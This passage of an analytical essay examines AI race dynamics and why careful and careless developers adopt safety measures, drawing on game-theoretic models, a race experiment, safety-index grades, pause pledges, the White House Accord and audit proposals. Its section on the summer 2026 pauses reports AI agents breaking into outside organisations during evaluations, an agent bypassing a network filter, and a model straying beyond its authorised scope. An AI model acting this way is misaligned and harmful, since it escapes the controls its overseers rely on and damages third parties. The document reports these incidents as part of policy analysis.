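This result helps explain how a developer that takes catastrophe seriously could behave like one that doesn't. But the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy and is equally dangerous. If the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing the catastrophe, waiting is worth −40 instead of −20, so a careless rival gives a careful developer another reason to hurry. That reason disappears if the rival would still deploy later, because going first would then add the careful developer's risk to the rival's.

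Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable when the harm from an AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of going first. Their players decide before the race begins, while Tan's are already racing and each assumes the other will accelerate. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers still think their rivals might stop. If they do, the size of the catastrophe can matter.

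### What people did in a simulated race

These models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han used a simulated race to test what people actually do. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company.

In every round, each player chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average under the stopping rule. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned small payments each round: 1 unit each if both played safe, 2 each if both played unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they chose differently.

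Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 338 participants, and neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held. They expected safer play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but 56% of moves were unsafe in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but found no significant relationship. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, 64% of moves were unsafe, significantly more than in the other two.

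The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis of patterns the researchers had not committed in advance to testing. The coefficients below come from their fullest statistical model. A positive coefficient means that unsafe play was more likely.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival played unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, if both had just played safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
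| Adjustment to the effect of each step ahead after one's own unsafe move | +0.466 | 0.011 |
| Played unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first coefficient means that a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, for a player who had just played safe and was in an average position. The effect of position is weaker than the experiment's title suggests. After two safe moves, each step ahead cut the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter, but this effect is not statistically significant if the model omits the first-round choice. After a player's own unsafe move and a rival's safe one, the coefficients add up to +0.17, so being ahead went with slightly more unsafe play. The response to a rival is also less certain in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, where its coefficient is 0.282 and its p-value 0.057. They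 caution that these are associations, since each move depends on all of both players' earlier moves.

Winners had played unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this, so it is not direct evidence for selection. Only unsafe moves give extra progress, so whoever finishes ahead must have made more of them. The rules also reward being slightly less careful than a rival. If both players are safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units. If one makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and earns 110.4. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player earns about 99 on average.

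The players were members of the public in a short game with one rival and no lawyers, customers or regulators. More importantly for worst-case measures, the setback fell only on the winner, so the experiment does not test Tan's argument about disasters that also hurt the loser. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies, but the setback still falls only on winners. Its title contrasts the models' "extreme policies" with the greater diversity of human play.

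The experiment therefore modestly supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it provides almost no evidence that careless competitors win, because the designers built that outcome into the game.

### When carelessness does not win

Accidents can remove a careless developer's advantage if that developer suffers the harm. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies in a theoretical version of their game. When the maximum private risk was 10%, always playing unsafe was favoured. At 90%, the best strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival's previous move. Their participants were much less cautious than that, so real people may still play unsafe when the risk should deter a calculating player.

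The timing of accidents matters too. A developer that has many small failures must stop to repair its systems and might lose the race as a result. But if a careless developer's first serious failure is the catastrophe, its carelessness gives it a lead until then. Tan expects the race to continue even after disasters short of extinction, as long as the winner still takes everything.

Customers might also penalise careless developers. A commenter in the discussion thread *ai arms race* suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. In Armstrong's model, some precautions would then add to a team's score instead of reducing it. This is plausible for precautions against faults that users notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It is much less plausible for precautions against rare catastrophes, because customers can't easily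 tell whether a product has them.

A careful developer can be safer when it has a large lead. In Armstrong's model, with e at 0.5 and µ at 1, a leader can choose total safety once its lead reaches 0.5. The chance of such a lead is 25% with two teams, 12.5% with three and about 3% with five. That threshold depends on the rivals fearing disaster. If the runner-up ignores the risk, the leader needs a lead of 1, which is practically impossible when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

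Danger can also make cooperation more attractive, the opposite of what the adoption paradox would suggest. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to Armstrong's model, under which the winner donates part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Losing the race then matters less, so the effective level of enmity falls. For example, suppose enmity (e) is 1, the winner pledges half its prize, and every firm values the donated half at 60% of what it would be worth if kept. Effective enmity drops to 0.625, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead raises its safety level from 0.3 to 0.48.

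Bova and colleagues found that firms more often had reason to join such a pledge when the competition was more dangerous, because there was more risk to remove. But the firms in their model all understand the danger and want to avoid it. A firm that thinks disaster is very unlikely, or doesn't mind it, has less to gain from joining. The pledge also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one careless developer could block it.

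## Which developers have adopted safety measures voluntarily?

If the adoption paradox describes the AI industry, the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe should take the fewest precautions. Nobody can measure that likelihood, but outsiders can compare the precautions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, with the help of 37 indicators that range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale where F is 0, C is 2.0 and A+ is 4.3.

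| Company | Overall grade (score) | Grade in winter 2025 | Published safety policy | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C (2.01) | C | Yes | C+ | D |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D | Yes | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | D | No | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | D- | No | F | F |
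| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D | Yes | D- | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | D | No | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | Not graded | No | F | F |

The best score is eight times the worst. The top three companies average 2.3 and the other six 0.75. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already described a clear divide between the same three and the rest. Since then only Meta's grade has risen, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have all dropped. (The comparison over time is rough, because the institute added two indicators and a new panel member.)

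This fits the premise that careless developers adopt few safety measures, but it fits less well with the fear that they are in the lead. The panel lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as the companies racing hardest toward the frontier, and these have the four highest grades. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies. xAI is an exception, since it competes near the frontier with a failing grade.

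Companies also differ much less on existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), the area closest to worst-case measures. Grades there range only from D+ to F, compared with B to F for governance. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders, which scored higher mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers. This fits Baumann's expectation that the market would not reward precautions against the worst outcomes.

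### Policies, audits and disclosure

Five of the nine companies have published a safety policy, which sets out how a company will look for severe risks in its models and what it will do about them. Having a policy is a weak sign of care by itself, since xAI has one and scores below two Chinese companies that don't. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's policy contains risk thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about deployment.

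The reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic has committed to third-party audits, but one reviewer saw "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm, for its flagship model in the index.

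Mistral and the three Chinese companies release open models, which users can download and modify. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral responded to being ranked last by saying the institute's framework does not suit its approach. This objection has some merit, because a company can't monitor or filter the use of a model that runs on somebody else's machines. But it can still test the model before release and say publicly which test results would make it withhold the model. These precautions arguably matter more when nobody can recall the model afterwards.

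The low Chinese grades may also reflect a different system of rules. The institute notes that US companies tend to make voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies look to binding regulations, official standards and even drafts of future laws. Chinese rules require security assessments before deployment, for example, and fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Companies that comply are taking precautions, though not voluntarily. But no binding national rule in China yet deals explicitly with frontier risks, so compliance does not make up for a lack of precautions against catastrophe. The reviewers described deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

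All these grades measure disclosure as well as conduct. The institute relies mostly on public documents, assumes that official reports are truthful and has difficulty telling a secretive company from a careless one. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its survey. The other four did not, though xAI had answered the previous one. Answering is itself one of the indicators, so a company that doesn't answer can lose marks both for not answering and for any good practices it didn't report. The companies' conduct could therefore differ less than their grades do, or more if some are better at writing policies than at following them.

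### Pledges to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's published plan for matching safeguards to its models' abilities. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

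Other developers have also retreated from their safety commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust requirements based on what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and Meta has backslid too. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

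In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety level increases with its lead over the runner-up. A pledge that applies only to a company with a large lead makes that behaviour written policy. The companies may have had other reasons for the changes, but the policies themselves refer to competitors, so competition is a likely cause.

This erosion differs from the adoption paradox. The four companies with the highest grades are the ones that weakened their pledges. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety policy to weaken. Competition seems to have made the careful companies less careful, which narrows the gap between best and worst without making anyone safer.

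In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause. As the institute points out, all of this support is conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals do not define what would start or end a pause.

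### The pauses of summer 2026

A few weeks later, some of these companies did stop parts of their own work. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model would reach a "critical" level of capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run.

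Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported breaches during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The widest pause came in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI also said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) also linked the pause to incidents, but to ones from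 earlier in the summer.

Two other decisions look more precautionary because the developers held back a product before its public release. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay of a Muse model to safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

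These steps slowed the companies in a close race, and OpenAI and Anthropic took them after weakening their pledges to pause. The wording of a policy was therefore a poor guide to what each company would do. But a break-in at another company is immediate, easy to trace and likely to bring in investigators, so the summer's pauses are weak evidence of how developers would treat diffuse or delayed harms.

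The announcements came from three of the four companies with the highest grades. None of the three companies with failing grades is known to have paused. This is what the paradox predicts, although companies that disclose little might have had incidents or pauses that nobody outside heard about. The best-documented dangerous behaviour of the summer came from the two companies at the top of the index, so a high grade did not keep their agents under control. These companies may have been more open about their failures, or their agents may have been more capable.

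### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed for their companies, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

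1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and have to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
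4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The Accord has no penalties, and the law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), noted that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who audits it and, within limits, what the audit examines.

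Five of the nine companies in the index signed, the same five that already had a published safety policy. This looks like adverse selection, the tendency of a voluntary scheme to attract those who need it least, but nationality explains it equally well. The five are American or American-owned and the meeting was at the White House, while the other four are Chinese or French. xAI's signature counts somewhat against the paradox because the company has a failing grade. But even a neglectful developer might make a promise that carries no penalties, so xAI's response to its audit will be more informative than its signature.

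So far the signatories have mostly set dates. A new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that its head, Jay Clayton, wants to turn the commitments into action, and that in October the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out a timetable that officials and companies agreed to on 3 December. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January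 date.

OpenAI moved sooner, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. Apollo, for instance, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. The team will publish two reports. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable.

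In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors and thought the assessors were good choices. But he argued that the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge. In September, after Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI was retreating from that pledge. Competition had led OpenAI to make a stronger commitment, but the difficulty came when it had to carry it out.

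### Audits for every frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published several months before the Accord, proposes a detailed system of outside checks. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to unpublished information, such as training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of decisions. They would look at the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release.

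The proposal ranks audits in four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess risks across the organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon.

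A baseline for all frontier developers makes sense because audits are meant to reveal missing safeguards. If audits are voluntary, a company with good safeguards has the most to gain from one, and a company without them has a reason to decline. The public then gets reliable information about the developers it was least worried about. In the earlier invented industry of four careful companies and one careless one, if an audit halves a company's risk, auditing the four careful companies lowers the total risk from about 23% to 22%, while auditing only the careless one lowers it to about 14%.

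Voluntary audits might still spread through concern for reputation. Once most developers have passed one, customers and investors could start to treat a refusal as a bad sign, and even a reluctant company might agree to an audit. This depends on customers and investors noticing and caring, and on the audits being comparable. A company that can pick a lenient auditor can get the same credit for meeting a lower standard.

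Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, and to require companies that sell to them to have explicit insurance cover for AI risks, rather than leave adoption to reputation. To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, they propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing. A separate body would audit the auditors. The Accord's third layer, as signed, has an outside auditor but none of these other measures.

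### Values, resources and scrutiny

Companies might adopt few safety measures because they can't afford the work, because their leaders don't care about the risk, or because nobody is monitoring them. Each calls for a different remedy, and the record gives some evidence about all three reasons.

Lack of money explains less than one might expect about which developers adopt safety measures. Meta is far richer than Anthropic but scores half as much. Alibaba is much larger than Z.ai, but their scores differ by only 0.01. Resources should matter most for expensive measures, such as broad testing by outside specialists, and smaller companies have an excuse for lacking those. But they also lack cheap ones, such as a published whistleblower policy, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have. Z.ai answered the institute's 35-question survey, while Alibaba Cloud did not.

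Scrutiny clearly has some effect. The Future of Life Institute observes that five companies published or updated their safety policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so part of this "voluntary" adoption was preparation for legal requirements. The summer's pauses followed incidents that became public, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. In its two-page summary, the institute says the index is also meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

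But developers that face criticism or strict regulation don't reliably take more care over safety. xAI has attracted plenty of criticism, including over reports that people used its Grok model to create sexualised images of minors, and its grade still fell from D to F. Mistral, which is based in the European Union, a leader in AI safety regulation, came last.

Those two cases suggest that a developer's values affect whether it adopts safety measures. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and described Mistral's leadership as consistently playing down the risks from frontier AI. At the other end of the index, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, and scrutiny alone is unlikely to have made it do that. Values can also change with personnel. The reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to risk after its leadership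 changed, in the same period that its grade rose.

Leaders' public statements are a poor measure of those values. Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law, while his company xAI said little about policy. The reviewers saw a similar gap between what Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in public and how Google behaved in politics.

Nine companies are too few to separate the three explanations statistically. The explanations also overlap, since a company that cares about safety will find money for it and invite scrutiny. Still, cheaper tools and shared auditors would mainly help a company like Z.ai, which has engaged with outsiders despite a modest budget, while publicity might persuade Meta. Neither approach is likely to be enough for a company whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated.

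## How much does one developer's restraint achieve if its rivals do not follow?

Anthropic and OpenAI support slowing down only if their competitors do the same. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) gives the usual reason: a company that pauses alone may fall years behind its rivals without reducing the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate that one developer's restraint does reduce the risk of catastrophe, but only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

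### How the model works

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research, which makes their AI systems more powerful. They spend 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Each developer's compute doubles every six months regardless of what it chooses.

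Danger comes from running a model at a given level of capability and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of research at the standard rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Slowing down gives this research more time but also means more months at each dangerous level.

A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys all three businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a basic value B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize Π. A developer's payoff is:

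U = (chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Π·p + B)

T is the month the developer completes the takeoff, r is the monthly discount rate (how much value a payoff loses per month of delay), and p is the developer's chance of winning the prize. A one-month head start multiplies the developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. The assumption that speed wins business is reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

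### When is a month's delay worth it?

Cumulative hazard, H, adds up the danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Let V be the reduction in H if every developer arrives a month later. A 75% risk corresponds to an H of about 1.39. If V is 0.083, the month's delay lowers H to about 1.30 and the risk to about 73%.

Under a common rule, all developers wait together and their chances of winning the prize stay the same. The only cost is the discount rate, so the delay is worthwhile when:

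V ≥ r

A developer in a race has to consider delaying alone:

1. Its own system causes 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of developers, so its delay lowers the total by only V/N.
2. It loses r because its payoff comes later.
3. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs κ(N−1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + N·B).
4. The delay is therefore worthwhile when V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N.

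Multiplying by N gives the condition for a race:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month and π at 50%. Under a common rule, developers accept a month's delay if it cuts hazard by at least 0.25%. In a race, they accept it only if it cuts hazard by at least 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much.

Part of the difference arises because a catastrophe would also ruin the rivals, so each developer bears only a third of the losses that its speed adds across the industry. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it adds 0.5 percentage points to the threshold. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points.

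| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
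| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row contains assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend 50% of their compute on research. The other rows follow from those choices.

Compute would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even a research share of 0.06% would by then be more than all the compute a developer had at the start. This assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same pace while hardly using them for research, which seems doubtful.

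Gan also shows that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead. Delayed publication or secret research would restore some of the incentive to race. A developer that wants to win has little reason to publish everything, so this solution also faces the adoption paradox.

### What happens when one developer slows down

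Gan then holds one developer to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one developer restrained | Risk if the same limit binds all three | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The world becomes safer in the first row, mostly because one of the three systems is much less dangerous. Gan's hazard figures imply that the risk would fall from 75% to about 61% even if the rivals stayed at 50%. The rivals' partial slowdown accounts for the remaining four points.

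A developer that slows down alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and under Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. A company that cares about catastrophe only because it would lose its own business would not choose restraint. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the coordinated pace would not hold, and that the White House Accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

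Rivals might also respond to restraint by speeding up. When one of N developers slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times the basic value B, and speed up if the prize is worth less. With three developers the threshold is 3, the ratio Gan assumes, so slowing slightly has no effect on the rivals. Their response is therefore one of the less certain parts of the model.

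### Why more safety research can lead to faster racing

If every developer had to devote 25% of its compute to safety, racing developers would put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would reduce it to 4.1%.

Better safety techniques have a similar drawback. If each month of safety research produced 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63% at the old pace. But a safer technology gives developers less reason to wait, so they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For improvements of 25% to 100%, faster racing cancels 26–34% of the reduction in risk.

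Safety research keeps at least about two thirds of its benefit even in a race. The true loss may be smaller, because developers in the model earn nothing from serving customers, while a real company would lose revenue by moving compute away from them.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% risk is at the high end of expert opinion, though Greenblatt gave the same figure for his Plan E. Gan repeats the main calculations with a full-speed risk of 25%. A racing developer then accepts a month's delay if it cuts hazard by at least 1.7%, which is about seven times the threshold under a common rule. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the difference in risk between racing and coordination is 21 percentage points, compared with 69 when the full-speed risk is 75%.

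The prize also explains less of that gap when the full-speed risk is lower. It accounts for 65% of the gap at a risk of 75%, and 44% at a risk of 25%. Each figure is an average of two calculations, because the result depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the hazard externality first. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, the model can't reproduce developers who choose to spend 50% on research, because the other incentives already push them past that level. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5–10%, although he argues that the risk should be higher in a scenario that assumes a full-speed takeoff.

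The value of one developer's restraint seems to depend less on the risk level. If rivals don't respond at all, Gan's figures imply that one developer achieves about 20% of the common rule's gain when the full-speed risk is 75%, and about 31% when it is 25%. Both are fairly close to the third one would expect from a company that causes a third of the danger.

A more serious limitation for the adoption paradox is that the developers are identical. None of them is neglectful. A developer that ignored catastrophe would have no reason to hold back and would spend 95% of its compute on capability research, the maximum once safety has its 5%. Putting such a developer into Gan's hazard formula gives these results:

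- If the other two race at 50%, the risk rises only from 75% to about 77%.
- If the other two keep to the coordinated pace, the risk rises from 6% to about 45%.

In a race, the neglectful developer differs little from the others. It does far more damage when the others are restrained, because it then causes nearly all of the remaining danger. Even the 45% figure may be too low, because it assumes that this developer does as much safety research as the others.

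Gan's companion paper on countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), comes closer to this situation. It includes a follower that is an independent source of catastrophe because its safety practices are "unpaced". The follower creates no hazard until it reaches the start of the takeoff period, and the leader could stop for some months and still be ahead. A large lead therefore gives a careful developer some time for safety work, but that time can eventually run out as a neglectful follower advances.

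### Agreements with penalties

A pledge might last if breaking it carried a large enough penalty. In Gan's model, a developer that speeds up by one month from the coordinated pace raises its expected payoff by about 2.7%, so the penalty would have to exceed that gain.

The Anh Han, who co-ran the race experiment, studied penalties with three colleagues in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Their model has two players, who can develop safely at speed 1 or unsafely at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner faces a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the prize is large and the race is short, there are three possibilities:

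| Probability of disaster | Range when s = 1.5 | Best for the players together | What players end up doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 1 − 1/s | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s) | 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| p > 1 − 1/(3s) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Only the middle range of risk needs outside intervention. A regulator that punishes all unsafe development can correct behaviour there, but it can also discourage risk-taking in the low-risk range, where taking risks leaves the players better off. The regulator would have to know the risk in advance to avoid this mistake, and early in a technology's development it usually doesn't.

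Han and his colleagues propose that players decide before the race whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A player who then breaks it is slowed down, either by the other player, who also loses something by punishing, or by an outside institution. Players who never committed face no penalty. In the simulations, this arrangement produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone and avoided over-regulation in the low-risk range.

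These results show that voluntary agreements can work between developers that prefer mutual safety to a mutual race. If a neglectful developer refuses to sign, the willing developer usually develops unsafely as well, leaving no agreement to enforce. The argument about over-regulation is also weaker for catastrophic risks, because a disaster in this model harms only the developer that took the risk. A 30% chance of disaster would not be worth encouraging if outsiders could die too.

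### Could restraint spread to rivals?

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one developer showing restraint first. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When there are more competitors, firms spend more on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, much like the players in Tan's "suicide region".

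According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development should cause its competitors to slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one developer makes a large cut, but not enough to match it. In both models, rivals slow down out of self-interest, so neither is a reason to expect the same from a company that dismisses the danger.

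Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety advances at a fixed rate g, measured against a maximum development speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, a summary of how dangerous it is to race from the point where capability and safety are level:

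- If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race and a lasting slowdown is impossible.
- If λ is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and matching the pace of safety are stable.
- If λ is above (1−g)α, matching the pace of safety is stable but constant racing is not.

In the middle range, restraint benefits a firm only if its rival eventually slows down too. In one example, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.9. A firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start. If the rival then slows down too, the formulas imply that the leader earns about 7% more. In the most dangerous range, a leader benefits from slowing briefly even if its rival never slows.

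They also disagree with Gan about safety research. In their model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because firms that advance only as fast as safety allows give up less growth, whereas in Gan's it reduces the benefit of waiting. Better safety techniques may therefore ease a race if developers treat safety as a limit on how fast they advance, but speed it up if developers treat it as a reason to worry less.

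Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that develops a more capable model privately may build a lead that its rival can't quickly reverse. In the middle range, restraint may survive only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner. This is a practical reason to give outside assessors the kind of access that OpenAI has given them, provided that rivals learn enough from the results.

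### A rival that might never stop

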